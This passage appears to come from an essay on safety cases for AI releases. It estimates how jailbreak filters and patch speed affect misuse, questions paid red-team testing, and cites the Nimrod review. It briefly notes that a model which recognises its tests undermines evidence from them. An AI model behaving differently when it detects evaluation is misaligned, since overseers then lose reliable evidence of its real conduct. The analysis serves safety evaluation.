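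Suppose, with invented figures, that one attack a year would succeed if an AI system were not released, and 20 would succeed if it were released without safeguards. If safeguards make nine in ten of the additional attackers give up, the total is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9, so the release adds 1.9 successful attacks a year. If somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the release adds about 10 that year if the developer takes six months to block it, but about 2.6 if the developer takes two weeks. The speed of the repair can therefore matter as much as the original strength of the filter.

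One objection is that such a calculation makes guesses look like measurements. The answer depends heavily on how many people want to build a weapon and how many hours they would persist, and testing a filter cannot show either. Paid testers may also be poor stand-ins for real attackers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers represented only some of the possible adversaries, and that they were paid for half-detailed answers and so had little reason to look for anything stronger.

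Different kinds of evidence can also share a weakness. If the benchmark, the regression tests and the paid testers all draw on the same list of known attacks, good results from all three add little to a good result from one. A model that recognises most of its tests affects every part of the argument that relies on how it behaves in those tests.

A more general objection is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it.

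Supporters of safety cases can answer that the review could find those errors because someone had written the argument down. When a developer publishes only a benchmark score, outsiders have to guess which assumptions connect the score to real use. But a written argument helps only if someone with access to the evidence and no stake in the release tries to refute it before the system goes into service.
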